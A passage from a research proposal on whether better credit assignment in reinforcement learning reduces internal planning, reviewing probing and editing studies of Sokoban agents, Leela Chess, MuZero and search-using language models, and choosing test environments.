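All the measures so far could miss the most important condition, that the plan influences what the agent does. One way to measure this influence is to edit the plan and count how often the agent follows the edit. The count depends heavily on how strong the edit is. When Bush and colleagues varied the strength, weak edits didn't change the plan, and very strong ones pushed the activations so far from normal that the agent no longer behaved sensibly. Editing more squares raised the count when the edits were weak and lowered it when they were strong.

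The best strength also differs between agents. Bush and colleagues added the probe's weights unchanged in their DRC(3,3), but had to multiply them by four in the DRC(9,1) and the ResNet. An experimenter who used a strength of one for every agent might have concluded that the DRC(9,1) and the ResNet hardly used their plans. The adaptive edits of Taufeeque and colleagues, which raise the probe's output to a chosen level, reduce this problem but do not remove it, because the best level ranged from 10 to 40 depending on the probe.

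The best layer can also differ between agents. In the DRC(9,1), edits to box routes worked much better at layer 6 than at layer 8, although the probe was slightly more accurate at layer 8. In the ResNet, edits worked very well at the first layer, although the probes were less accurate there than at later layers. To compare agents fairly, researchers would express edit strength relative to the typical size of the activations, choose the best strength and layer for each agent on one set of levels, and report the success rate on another.

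Even then, a low success rate may mean either that the agent does not depend on the plan or that it rejected a bad edit. The edits should therefore steer the agent toward one of several equally good routes, so that it has no reason to reject them. One level in Taufeeque and colleagues' study had equally good paths to the left and right. Without an edit, their agent took three steps to the right, came back and went left. An edit on the first step made it commit to one side.

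Some edits will produce nonsense, and counting these as evidence of planning would inflate the score. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) handles a similar problem by labeling such cases "can't say" and excluding them from the results. A Sokoban experimenter could do the same when an edited agent wanders or gets stuck, but should report how many cases were excluded for each agent.

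The alternative to redirecting the plan is to erase it and measure the loss in solved levels. Since erasing anything may do harm, the useful quantity is the difference from a control:

$$R = S_{\text{control}} - S_{\text{plan}}$$

Here S is the share of levels the agent solves after erasing either the plan or an equally large set of activations that do not carry the plan. For 37 path channels in the network Taufeeque and colleagues studied, R is about 31 percentage points. Researchers could use their automatic method of labeling channels to repeat this measurement in agents trained from different seeds.

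Their method erases only what the channels have carried over from earlier steps, so it measures reliance on a remembered plan. It would have little effect on an agent that rebuilt its whole plan before every move. To cover that case, the experimenter could also remove the plan at every tick by subtracting the part of the activations that the probe reads. The control would remove the same number of random directions, scaled to change the activations by the same amount.

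### Pacing

Delays in an agent's behavior can also show that it needs time to plan. The network studied by Taufeeque and colleagues could not stand still, and it sometimes walked in a circle back to its starting square without touching a box. They call this pacing and recorded 13,702 such cycles on medium levels, most of which began within the first five moves of an episode.

The cycles tend to occur when the plan is poor. On hard levels, the box probe's F1 score was 51% at the start of a cycle, compared with 68% at the same time step in episodes where the agent was not cycling. The score then rose by 0.96 points per step during cycles and 0.60 points outside them. Taufeeque and colleagues matched the steps by time, not by plan quality, so part of this difference may arise because a worse plan has more room to improve.

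Better evidence comes from giving the agent time to think without cycling. Adding six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the early cycles. Taufeeque and colleagues also replaced cycles that were about to begin with the same number of thinking steps. In at least 60% of levels, for at least 30 steps afterward, the agent made the same moves it would have made after the cycle. Most cycles therefore seem mainly to give the agent extra computation.

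A raw count of cycles would still be a poor measure. Thinking steps removed only about 60% of the early cycles in a DRC(1,1), which suggests that more of its pacing was accidental. Taufeeque and colleagues' agent also walks in circles until time runs out once a level has become unsolvable, so an agent that makes more levels unsolvable would appear to plan more. A better measure is the number of cycles per episode that occur before the first push and disappear when the agent gets thinking steps. If the agent can stand still, pauses should count too, because training with a smaller penalty for pausing led the network to replace cycles with pauses.

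Pacing has another weakness in this experiment. An agent that paces gives up reward now for a better result later, so learning when to pace is itself a credit assignment problem. Stronger credit assignment might teach an agent to pace more often where pacing improves the result, even if the agent planned less within each move.

### A plan that the final move does not follow

An agent can have a working planning mechanism and still choose its moves on other grounds. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found this in the network behind Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program. Earlier research had shown that the network looks ahead. On some puzzles, its activations represent the player's second move in the winning line, and disturbing those activations makes the correct first move less likely. Sandmann and colleagues calculated which move the network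 would choose if it stopped after each of its 15 layers. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer favored the winning move but the network's final choice was a different move.

The look-ahead still operated in the puzzles that the network failed. Probes predicted the later move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in the puzzles it solved. Probes on an untrained network also did worse on the failed puzzles, so part of that gap comes from the positions themselves. Cutting a single connection that carries information about the later move often made the correct first move less likely, as it did in the solved puzzles.

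The difference arose in the late layers, which increasingly favored safe play, while the winning line in 87% of the failed puzzles involved a sacrifice. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the activations to reduce this preference, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles. In a separate set, the adjusted network also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the adjustment must have done more than recover solutions that earlier layers had found. Leela's network learned by imitating the results of an explicit search, so model-free agents may not show the same pattern as often.

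Stronger credit assignment could produce something similar in Sokoban. The agent might keep forming routes while learned preferences about particular pushes decided more of its moves. Probe accuracy and plan improvement over ticks would then stay the same, but erasing the routes would harm performance less. Under Bush and colleagues' definition, a plan counts only if it influences behavior, so this agent would be planning on fewer of its moves.

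This suggests measuring reliance move by move as well as over whole levels. Nainani and colleagues did something similar for language models, counting a prediction as planned only if the activations encoded a later word and suppressing that encoding changed both the later word and the words in between. By this test, a small model, Gemma-2-2B, switched between planning and improvising within a single programming task. In Sokoban, an experimenter could erase the plan just before each move, record how often the move changes, and subtract how often it changes after the control erasure. The difference would estimate the share of moves that depend on the plan, and it could show an effect even when the agent still solves the level.

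### A small battery of measures

No single measure is reliable enough, but four of them have different weaknesses and would be practical to use together:

- **Decoded plan:** how often the routes read by a probe would solve the level under the rules of the game, compared with the random-network baseline.
- **Thinking-time curve:** the net gain in solved levels at several numbers of thinking steps.
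- **Corridor test:** the cost in thinking steps of each extra square, together with the matched levels in which the greedy push is harmless.
- **Reliance:** the effect of erasing the plan, compared with the control, on both solved levels and individual moves.

Reliance should count most because it is the only one of the four measures that directly tests whether the plan affects behavior. But reliance and the decoded-plan measure both depend on finding the plan first, so a change in how an agent stores its routes could lower both even if the agent plans just as much. The thinking-time curve and the corridor test need no probe and can expose that error. Pacing is a useful additional observation, but it is too closely tied to the treatment to be a main measure.

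The table shows how to interpret some likely patterns in the agent with stronger credit assignment, assuming both agents solve the same share of levels.

| Decoded plan | Thinking-time gain | Corridor levels | Reliance | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | Smaller | Solved at once at every length, but the agent also avoids the harmless push | Lower | Learned rules have replaced some planning |
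| As good, and complete after fewer ticks | Smaller | Each extra square costs less time, and the agent makes the harmless push | Unchanged | The agent plans as much but faster |
| Unchanged | Smaller | Thinking steps make little difference | Lower | Plans still form, but fewer moves depend on them |
| Worse | Unchanged | Unchanged | Lower | The probe is missing a plan stored in another form |

Only the first and third patterns would support the hypothesis. The second would count against it, even though the thinking-time gain had fallen. If the fourth appeared, researchers would need new probes before drawing a conclusion.

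Before using the battery to compare training methods, the experimenter should try it on agents that ought to differ widely in how much they plan. An agent that has memorized ten levels should rely on a plan much less in those levels than an agent trained on 900,000 levels does in new ones. An untrained DRC should not rely on one at all. If the battery cannot separate these agents, it is unlikely to detect the smaller difference that a change in credit assignment might cause.

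## The closest existing comparisons and what they leave unsettled

The studies closest to testing the hypothesis either measure changes in planning or deliberation without varying credit assignment, or vary credit assignment without measuring how planning inside the network changes.

### Planning over the course of a training run

Bush and colleagues compared probe accuracy with thinking-time gain in the 50 copies of their agent saved during the first 50 million steps. The two rose together, and the agent reliably benefited from extra time only once probes could read its future moves well from the last layer, as we would expect if the agent plans with the map that the probes read. But all the copies come from one run, so the evidence would be more convincing if a jump in probe accuracy between neighboring copies predicted a jump in the gain.

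The first 50 million steps are also too early to test substitution, which predicts that planning fades late, once the agent has had time to store answers. Taufeeque and colleagues followed their network for about 2 billion steps and tracked how many more levels it solved with eight thinking steps than with none. Most of this gain appeared within 70 million steps, and it grew slightly until about 200 million. It then held steady on hard levels and slowly shrank on medium ones.

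The decline on medium levels is consistent with amortization. Over 2 billion steps, the network played each of its 900,000 training levels at least 18 times on average, so it had many chances to store answers. Stored patterns are less likely to solve hard levels, so under this explanation the gain there would last.

However, at least three other explanations fit equally well:

- **Less room to improve.** The network solved 47.9% of medium levels after 100 million steps and 76.6% after 2 billion. At the end, six thinking steps added 4.7 percentage points, which is about a fifth of the levels still unsolved. Rescuing the same fifth at 100 million steps would have added more than 10 points. The gain can therefore halve while the network's ability to use extra time stays the same.
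- **Better timing.** Taufeeque and colleagues themselves speculate that the network learned better heuristics for when to think on medium levels. An agent that paces when it needs to has already taken the time that the experimenter offers, so it may be planning as much as before, or more.
- **Faster planning.** The network may finish its plan in fewer ticks.

Erasing the plan in saved copies of the network from different stages of training would help separate these explanations. If the network had stored its answers, erasing the plan would do less harm in later copies. If it had only learned to plan faster or at better moments, the harm should stay about the same.

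Even a confirmed decline in planning would be weak evidence about the effect of credit assignment. Credit assignment for distant rewards probably improves during a run because the value function becomes more accurate. But the agent also becomes more skilled and sees each level more times, and in this case the learning rate fell by a factor of 100. A single run cannot separate the effects of these changes.

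### Making pauses cheaper

Taufeeque and colleagues deliberately changed a training condition by retraining their DRC(3,3) with an added option to stand still. Every move still carried a penalty of 0.1, but the penalty for a pause was 0.05, 0.07, 0.09 or 0.1, depending on the run. They trained three seeds at each pause penalty for 800 million steps. They reasoned that if the original network paced in circles to gain time, the retrained ones should pause instead when the penalty for pausing is lower, and the total time spent stalling should stay about the same.

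That is roughly what happened. As the penalty for pausing fell, the networks paused more often, while the total number of steps in cycles, counting pauses, stayed level or fell slightly. The networks still sometimes walked in circles, which suggests that a small part of this behavior is accidental.

This is the nearest model for the missing study. It varies one training parameter, the penalty for pausing, and repeats each condition with several seeds. It starts from a definite prediction and measures deliberation as the outcome. The missing study could use the same basic design but vary the quality of credit assignment instead.

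The steady total is weaker evidence than it looks, because the treatment was mild. Suppose the final reward of 10 is thirty moves away, the median solution length in the training set. At a discount of 0.97, it is worth about 4.0, and one step of delay reduces that value by 0.12, in addition to the penalty for pausing. Halving the penalty therefore lowers the total loss from a one-step pause from 0.22 to 0.17, a drop of less than a quarter. A network could be quite sensitive to this loss and still show little change.

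The outcome is also a count of steps, which cannot show whether the retrained networks relied more or less on plans within each move. Skill changed too, with the share of medium levels solved falling from 70% to 60% across the conditions. With only three seeds per group, there is a one in ten chance that every run in either group will have a higher count than every run in the other, even if the treatment has no effect.

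### More computation under the same learning rule

Another way to influence deliberation is to change how much computation the network can do per move. In *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning*, Ghugare, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2026) built a small recurrent network that applies the same block of weights N times before each action, so raising N adds computation but not parameters. They used the same learning algorithm within each group of tasks and trained five seeds per condition.

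More passes usually helped. In the hardest tasks, which included carrying boxes to targets on a grid, performance rose by up to ten times between one pass and ten. In Lights Out, a puzzle in which pressing a switch also flips its neighbors, the ten-pass network solved 72.3% of training tasks on the larger board, while a deep network without recurrence solved 0.3% despite having several times as many parameters. The recurrent networks also outperformed this deep network on most unseen tasks that needed longer solutions than any in training.

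Ghugare and colleagues then asked whether extra computation helps because the agent collects better experience or because it learns more from the same experience. They trained a passive agent on the data that an active agent collected. The largest improvement came when a passive agent with five passes learned from an active agent with one. A one-pass agent that learned from a five-pass agent's data did worse than a one-pass agent that collected its own. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from what the network can compute.

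They also estimated how much return an agent loses when a separately trained one-pass policy replaces the five-pass policy for a few moves. The loss was greatest in the first half of an episode, a pattern that resembles the early pacing in Sokoban.

These experiments vary computation and hold credit assignment fixed, which is the reverse of what the missing experiment would do. They show that what an agent learns depends on more than its learning rule, so a Sokoban comparison has to give both agents the same number of ticks. But Ghugare and colleagues did not look for plans inside their networks, so the extra passes might support planning or some other slow computation.

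The passive-agent design could also be used to train two passive networks on the same stream of Sokoban episodes, each with a different method of credit assignment. Differences in experience then could not explain a difference in planning. But agents often learn poorly from data they did not collect, and this may have happened to the one-pass agent.

### Two Sokoban agents with different λ

The existing Sokoban studies contain an accidental comparison of credit assignment. Bush and colleagues and Taufeeque and colleagues both trained a DRC(3,3) agent with IMPALA, a discount of 0.97 and stretches of 20 moves, but the first group set the trace parameter λ to 0.97 and the second set it to 0.5. Before V-trace's corrections, a temporal-difference error ten steps after a push therefore counts towards that push with a weight of 0.54 in the first agent and less than 0.001 in the second. The second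 agent had to learn about nearly all delayed rewards through its value function.

Both agents learned to plan. This rules out an extreme version of the hypothesis, that crediting actions directly over ten or twenty steps is enough to prevent planning. It also shows that planning can develop with almost no such credit.

The comparison cannot show which agent plans more, because too much else differed. One agent trained for 250 million steps and the other for 2 billion. The penalty per step was 0.01 for the first and 0.1 for the second, and only the first could stand still. One agent saw symbols, while the other saw colored pixels. The two groups also tested their probes on different levels and edited the plans in different ways.

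Most of these differences would disappear if one group retrained its agent with the other's λ and applied the same tests to both agents. That would probably be the easiest first version of the missing experiment to run.

### Search during training and search when acting

Agents with a hand-written planner offer a cleaner change in credit assignment. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) analyzed the components of MuZero, which uses tree search both to choose its moves and to train its policy network to imitate the search results. They expected the use in training to matter most, because comparing the outcomes of different actions allows more precise credit assignment.

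They switched the uses on and off separately in eight tasks, including Sokoban, with ten seeds for each. Where the search was off, the training targets came from looking only one step ahead. The table scales scores so that an untrained policy gets 0% and the full agent gets 100%.

| Version | Search sets training targets | Search picks moves in training | Search picks moves in the test | Median score |
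|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-Step | No | No | No | 46.7% |
| Learn | Yes | No | No | 68.5% |
| Data | No | Yes | No | 66.7% |
| Learn+Data | Yes | Yes | No | 90.3% |
| Full MuZero | Yes | Yes | Yes | 100% |

The first two rows are the closest to a pure change in credit assignment. Both agents collect experience by following their own policy network, but they differ in how far ahead the search looks when selecting which actions to reinforce. Looking further raised the median score by about 22 points. Sokoban was one of three tasks that benefited more from better targets than from better experience.

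Using search in the test raised the median by only about 10 points, and only Go and Acrobot, a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum, benefited strongly. Extra search in the test helped slightly in Sokoban. This seems to be good evidence for substitution, because an agent that had learned from search needed little of it when acting.

But the search that became almost unnecessary was a program outside the policy network. The network may have stored the answers or learned to work them out internally. Either would produce the same scores, and Hamrick and colleagues did not probe the network to find out which had happened. Applying probes and edits to the policy networks from the One-Step and Learn versions would come close to the missing study, though in a model-based agent.

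Their maze experiments show more directly what search can add when training is limited. They trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes from a simplified Pac-Man and tested them on new ones. Search with an exact simulator helped more when the agent had seen fewer mazes, which also fits substitution. But performance leveled off well below what direct training on the new mazes would have achieved, so search made up for only part of the missing experience.

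In Sokoban, Hamrick and colleagues found that their agent did much worse when it looked one step ahead along all five moves and took the one with the highest estimated value than when it followed its policy network. They suggest that the value estimates are unreliable for moves the policy rarely makes. If the same is true of a DRC, credit assigned through its value function may be least accurate for unusual pushes, including the ones it most needs to discover.

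### Easier credit assignment in a frozen network

In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) made credit assignment easier and also examined the network's internals. They trained a sequence model to imitate agents that visited colored locations in a certain order, then froze its weights. A second network learned to steer the frozen model's activations with controllers. Each controller typically led the model to one location over many steps.

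Reinforcement learning then chose among these controllers instead of choosing single moves. The only reward came after the agent visited a complete sequence of locations, which the frozen model did by chance about once in a million attempts. Choosing controllers leaves far fewer decisions before the reward, so it is easier to work out which ones mattered. The method solved these tasks, while standard reinforcement learning on single moves failed.

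Another comparison suggests that credit assignment was part of the reason. Kobayashi and colleagues trained a version that had to pick a new controller at every step. It also succeeded fairly often at the start, so it had rewards to learn from, but it failed to learn within a million episodes. They ran each method 30 times, with ten different pretrained models.

They also used probes to read the current destination from the model's activations, and showed that editing those activations could direct the model through new sequences. The study therefore combines a change in credit assignment with causal tests and many runs. But the frozen model had learned its representations of destinations by imitation, before reinforcement learning began, so better credit assignment could neither strengthen nor weaken them. Testing the hypothesis would require letting reinforcement learning change the network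 that holds the plan.

### Credit assignment and web-style searches

The most direct comparison of credit methods uses language models that look up information to answer questions. In *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained such models with four methods on the same 9,000 questions and counted how often each one queried a local collection of Wikipedia text. The table gives their results for one model, Qwen3-8B. The last column gives the count after training with twice as many questions per batch.

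| Method | How it credits a step | Correct answers | Searches per question | Searches, larger batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | Every step shares the credit for the final answer | 49.5% | 1.72 | 2.05 |
| GiGPO | Also compares steps taken from similar situations | 47.2% | 1.62 | 1.44 |
| IGPO | Rewards a step for making the correct answer more likely | 49.1% | 2.99 | 1.47 |
| Tree-GRPO | Compares attempts that branch from a shared beginning | 44.6% | 2.07 | 2.06 |

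In the main setting, the Search-R1 and IGPO agents were almost equally accurate, but IGPO searched far more. When the batch size changed, IGPO searched less than Search-R1. GiGPO was more consistent, leading to fewer searches than Search-R1 in all five combinations of model and query format and at every batch size tested. Its queries also found more of the relevant documents than those of the untrained model.

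The GiGPO result is weak evidence for substitution, because the explanation that Zhao and colleagues give has little to do with more accurate credit. GiGPO discounts the final reward according to a step's distance from the end, which favors short attempts. IGPO rewards the agent for individual searches, and when the final answer is wrong these rewards dominate the update, so the agent learns to keep searching. The methods therefore changed the agents' incentives as well as how training assigned credit. IGPO also scored final answers by a more lenient rule, and the learning rate varied between methods to keep training from collapsing. Zhao and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so it is unclear how much the counts vary by chance.

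A query also differs from internal search. It brings in facts that the model may not have, whereas a Sokoban agent can see the whole board and has to work out what follows from it. A language model could compare many approaches internally and send one well-chosen query, or send three out of habit without comparing anything. The number of queries is more like the number of times a Sokoban agent paces, because both count outward actions that may accompany deliberation but that training can encourage or discourage for other reasons.

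### Three requirements that no study combines

A test of the hypothesis needs to change only credit assignment, measure internal planning causally in each condition, and include enough training runs to distinguish the effect from chance.

| Comparison | Clean change in credit assignment | Causal measure of internal planning in each condition | Runs per condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved copies (Bush and colleagues) | No | No | 1 |
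| Cheaper pauses (Taufeeque and colleagues) | No | No | 3 |
| More computation (Ghugare and colleagues) | No | No | 5 |
| Sokoban agents with different λ | No, much else differed | Yes, but with different tests | Mainly 1 |
| MuZero with and without search (Hamrick and colleagues) | Largely, between One-Step and Learn | No | 10 per task |
| Internal controllers (Kobayashi and colleagues) | Partly | Only before the treatment | 30 |
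| Language agents (Zhao and colleagues) | No, rewards and discounting also differed | No | No repeats reported |

Bush and colleagues left the role of training factors to future work, giving network design and environment dynamics as examples. They did not mention credit assignment, and none of these comparisons shows whether it also plays a role.

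## Choosing an environment

Testing the hypothesis requires a task in which long-delay credit assignment is hard and planning is useful. Most existing tasks meet only one of these conditions. An agent can usually follow a simple rule to solve tasks designed to test credit assignment. Sokoban requires planning, but it gives the agent rewards long before the level is finished.

### Sokoban pays along the way

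Sokoban's usual rewards (+1 for each box placed, −1 for each removed, +10 for finishing and a small penalty per step) come from *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Racanière, Weber and colleagues, 2017). Racanière and colleagues added the smaller rewards because an agent that moves at random almost never solves a level, so without them it would have nothing to learn from. An agent choosing randomly among four directions has about a one in 10¹⁸ chance of finding a particular 30-move solution. The −1 stops the agent from repeatedly collecting +1 by pushing the same box on and off a target.

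The step penalty was 0.1 in the 2017 scheme, and Taufeeque and colleagues kept that value. Guez and colleagues say they follow the same scheme but print 0.01, as do Bush and colleagues. Over a full episode of 120 steps, a penalty of 0.1 adds up to 12, and a penalty of 0.01 adds up to 1.2. Every agent should have the same penalty, and 0.01 seems better because more of the return then depends on the delayed reward.

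The box rewards considerably shorten the delay between moves and rewards. Suppose an agent solves a typical level in 30 moves and places its boxes at steps 10, 17, 24 and 30. With a discount of 0.97, the four box rewards add 2.2 to the return at the start, and the +10 for finishing the level adds 4.0. More than a third of the return comes from placing individual boxes, so a training method that handles only short delays can still learn a good deal.

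### Separating delay from look-ahead

The experimenter needs to lengthen the delay without making the task require more look-ahead, and the reverse. Choosing longer Sokoban levels would change both at once. The two properties give four combinations:

| | Little look-ahead | Much look-ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **Short delay** | Key-to-door with no middle phase | Sokoban with a solver scoring every move |
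| **Long delay** | Key-to-door with a 90-step middle phase | Sokoban with the +10 arriving late |

An environment can require much look-ahead and still reward moves after a short delay, because a solver can evaluate each move as soon as the agent makes it. In *Potential-based Reward Shaping in Sokoban*, Yang, Preuss and Plaat (2021) used the search algorithm A\* to estimate how many steps remained to a solution, and rewarded the agent for reducing that number. With 20 steps remaining, a move along the shortest solution adds 1 to the reward, and a push that makes the level unsolvable subtracts 21. Even with this immediate feedback, the agent has to look ahead to avoid such a push on a new level.

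This method is practical only for small puzzles. Yang and colleagues used levels with one to three boxes, whose shortest solutions averaged about 12 moves or fewer. Taufeeque and colleagues' A\* solver needed between a few seconds and 15 minutes on one processor to solve a single four-box level, which is far too long to run after every move. An experiment on full-size levels would have to use the standard rewards as the short-delay condition, although they still leave some long delays.

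If better credit assignment replaces planning, it should reduce planning most in tasks with long reward delays and a strong need for look-ahead. When the delay is short, the better method has less to improve. In tasks that need little look-ahead, both agents should rely little on planning, so a planning measure that gives high values there is probably detecting something else.

### Key-to-door tasks

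Meulemans and colleagues tested COCOA on a key-to-door task, in which a key at the start opens a door at the end. *Adaptive Pairwise Weights for Temporal Credit Assignment* (2021) describes a version on a small grid. The agent spends 15 steps in a room with the key, 90 steps collecting apples and 15 steps in a room with the door. Opening the door gives a reward of 10, but picking up the key gives no immediate reward.

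The apples make the problem harder because their rewards are random. Each pays μτ with probability 1/τ and otherwise nothing, where

$$\tau = \frac{\sigma^2}{\mu^2} + 1$$

which gives an average of μ and a variance of σ². Suppose that μ is 1 and σ² is 25. An apple then pays 26 about once in 26 times, and the total from ten apples has a standard deviation of about 16. This is larger than the reward for the door, so a learner that credits the key with everything that follows needs many episodes to detect its value.

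Performance on these tasks differs between methods of credit assignment. In *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment* (2021), an ordinary agent did not consistently pick up the key, while an agent using the paper's method learned to do so and still collected all the apples. *Decision Transformer* (2021) trained agents on recordings of random play. Methods using hindsight could learn the task, while temporal-difference learning, which passes value estimates back step by step, did poorly. More recently, *Look Back* (2026) used a simplified version of the task, on which one baseline scored 40.3 ± 18.8%.

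But picking up the key is the right choice in every episode. The agent has to find its way across a small room, but it never has to compare plans. In a variant from *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value* (2018), the key opens a door that hides a colored square, and the agent has to match the color after another distracting phase. Credit has to pass through more stages, but the agent can still use the same strategy every time. Boxworld, one of the games that Guez and colleagues used, is a key task that needs planning. Each key works only once, so opening the wrong box can leave the agent stuck, and the right order changes from level to level.

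The version of key-to-door in *Adaptive Pairwise Weights for Temporal Credit Assignment* has other advantages. It places the agent and key at random in each episode. It also shows the agent whether it has the key, so the test does not depend on memory. The true value of taking the key is easy to calculate, because it is 10 times the resulting increase in the chance of opening the door. The experimenter would have to turn off the discount, since at 0.97 a reward of 10 that arrives 100 steps later is worth only 0.48.

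### RUDDER's tasks and the two-step task

The artificial tasks that Arjona-Medina and colleagues designed for RUDDER, their method of moving rewards to earlier steps, need even less look-ahead. In Trace-Back, an agent makes 20 moves on a grid, but only the first two matter. Going up and then right gives a reward of −50 immediately and 150 at the end, while any other opening gives 50 immediately and nothing later. There are 16 possible openings, so the agent only has to learn which one is best. In The Choice, the agent controls only the first of a series of steps. The experimenter can adjust the delay, calculate the true value of every action and train an agent with very little compute. However, the original agents had no network to probe, and a network trained on these tasks would need almost no planning.

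The two-step task from psychology looks more promising because psychologists designed it to distinguish planning from habit. A person first chooses between two options, A and B. A usually leads to one room and B to another, but occasionally each leads to the other room. The person then makes a second choice, which is rewarded with a probability that slowly changes. Suppose A leads to the room that B usually leads to, and the person is rewarded there. Someone who plans will now tend to choose B, the more reliable way back to that room, while someone who just repeats rewarded actions will choose A again.

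A model-free agent can imitate the planner with a rule such as "if the last win was in B's room, choose B." The room each option usually leads to stays the same, so a recurrent network has time to learn this rule and can then apply it without considering where B leads. Its choices alone therefore cannot show whether it plans. The task takes little compute, and its true action values are easy to calculate from the current probabilities. However, the reward comes immediately after the second choice, and adding a delay would not require the agent to plan more steps ahead.

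### Mini PacMan

Bush and colleagues looked for plans in one other game, Mini PacMan. The agent moves through a maze, eating food and avoiding ghosts. It gets a reward of +1 for food and +2 for a power pill, and for 20 turns after taking a pill it can also eat ghosts for +5 each. Bush and colleagues trained a DRC(3,3) for 250 million steps, with a program generating a new maze for each episode.

Bush and colleagues first tried the concept that had worked for the agent's path in Sokoban, which is the direction from which the agent will next enter each square. They found little evidence that the network represents it. Limiting the prediction to the next 16 steps worked better, but only in part. Probes that read a single square could predict fairly well whether the agent would visit that square, but they were much better at also predicting the direction when they read a three-by-three patch.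 Bush and colleagues could not tell whether the network stores only the visits at each square or spreads the directions over neighboring squares.

The decoded paths often looked like plans: connected routes that developed over time. They tended to end at a pill or an edible ghost rather than after a fixed number of steps, which may explain why a 16-step limit fits them poorly. The agent also seemed to rewrite large parts of its plan as it went. Bush and colleagues called these results preliminary and reported no edits to test whether the paths affect the agent's behavior.

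An experimenter could not yet compare planning between two Mini PacMan agents, because a difference in probe scores might only mean that the 16-step concept fits one agent better. Rewards also come with little delay, since nearly every new square gives one. The experimenter would have to get true action values from replays and, in the version that Guez and colleagues used, average them over the ghosts' random movements.

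### Holding Sokoban's reward until the end

The simplest way to add delay to Sokoban is to remove the box rewards and give a single reward when the agent finishes the level. Language-model researchers already do this with very short puzzles. *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses levels with one box and a solution of at most eight moves, and gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. In full-size levels, the baseline agent might never learn, because it would almost never see a reward.

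It is uncertain how likely this is. Yang and colleagues' agent solved only about 20% of two- and three-box levels without the solver's help, even though it received the standard box rewards. But they trained a small network for only about 50,000 steps, while Guez and colleagues' DRC took 20 million steps to solve 80% of four-box levels, so the smaller network's failure is weak evidence about how a DRC would perform. Neither study removed the box rewards.

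*Solving Sokoban with forward-backward reinforcement learning* (2021) proposes working backwards from the solved position to help an agent that receives only a final reward. It also discusses a related method in which training starts near the goal and gradually moves the starting point away. Either method could help the baseline learn. But starting near the goal also shortens the delay before the reward early in training, which partly undoes the change the experimenter wanted to make.

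End-only reward has two further problems. First, the delay before the reward still grows with the length of the solution, so the levels that need the most look-ahead also have the longest delays. Second, removing the box rewards removes an incentive for bad moves. In the corridor levels, for example, the fatal push earns an immediate +1, and planning helps the agent avoid it. Without that +1, the agent might plan less simply because avoiding the push takes less planning.

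### Delaying only the reward for success

A better option is to keep the box rewards and delay only the +10 until D steps after the agent solves the level. During the wait, the solved board stays visible and the agent's moves do nothing. The levels are the same for every D, so they should require the same amount of look-ahead, and the box rewards still help the agent get started.

The experimenter would have to turn off the discount and the step penalty during the wait. Otherwise, at a discount of 0.97, a 40-step wait would reduce the value of the +10 reward to about 3.0 at the moment of success, making the quick +1 rewards relatively more attractive. With both turned off, any given policy's expected return is the same at every D.

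If each training update covers 20 moves, as in the standard agent, delaying the +10 reward by at least 20 steps after the last push keeps every push out of the update that contains the reward. But a solved board is easy to recognize, so the delay may matter only early in training. Once the value function V has learned that four boxes on four targets lead to +10, the last push gets credit immediately, and the remaining problem is the same as in ordinary Sokoban.

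Random rewards during the wait, like those from the apples, would make V slower to learn the value of a solved board. These rewards should average zero, and the same wait should follow failed levels, so that the agent gains nothing by reaching or avoiding the wait. Nobody appears to have trained a DRC on such a task, so it is unclear whether this design would keep credit assignment difficult for long enough.

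A small pilot could try waits of 0, 10, 20, 40 and 80 steps and keep the longest at which the baseline still learns to solve most levels. Taufeeque and colleagues' DRC solved 95.4% of ordinary test levels after 100 million steps, so one such run for each wait would take 500 million moves, a quarter of their full training run. The budget should count only moves made before the wait, because a 40-step wait after a 30-move solution more than doubles the total number of steps.

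If even a short delay prevents learning, the experimenter should remove the random rewards first. If the baseline learns easily at every delay, the experimenter could hold back half of each box reward until the end, as a step towards giving all of the reward at the end.

### One main task and one check

The table compares the candidates on the practical requirements.

| Task | Planning probes | New levels | True action values | Training cost |
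|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, all reward at the end | Validated under standard rewards | Yes | Search or replays | At least 250 million steps; may fail |
| Sokoban, late +10 | Validated under standard rewards | Yes | Search or replays | About 250 million moves, plus waiting |
| Key-to-door | Apparently none | Yes | Easy to calculate | Probably low |
| RUDDER's artificial tasks | None for the original agents | Little to vary except the delay | Exact | Very low |
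| Mini PacMan | Partial, with no reported edits | Yes | Replays | 250 million steps |
| Two-step task | Apparently none | Not needed | Exact | Low |

Sokoban with a delayed +10 reward is the best main environment because it is the only candidate that combines an adjustable delay, a constant need for look-ahead, and probes whose causal role researchers have tested. Each agent would need its own probes, but the experimenter would know which concepts to try first.

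Sokoban also allows exact calculations on a sample of levels. A board with 35 open squares has about 1.6 million arrangements of the agent and four boxes, few enough for a program to work out which positions are still solvable and in how many moves. This gives the value of a push under optimal play, but its value under the agent's own imperfect policy still has to come from replays.

The grid version of key-to-door is the best way to check whether the new training method credits an action correctly after a delay of about 100 steps. A DRC can play it with few changes, and the test takes little compute. A method that fails there is unlikely to be worth a full set of Sokoban runs. Success would not guarantee that the method works in Sokoban, where the value of a position is much harder to predict.

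The standard medium and hard Sokoban test sets consist of levels that earlier DRC agents failed. Those agents learned by the standard method, so the sets may overrepresent that method's weaknesses. An agent trained differently could do better on them without being better at Sokoban in general. A fairer test would use a solver to select new levels, for example by the length of the shortest solution or by whether putting the first box on its nearest target makes the level unsolvable. New levels are easy to obtain, since Racanière and colleagues' generator produced 40 million with fewer than 0.7% repeats.

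## Confounds and their controls

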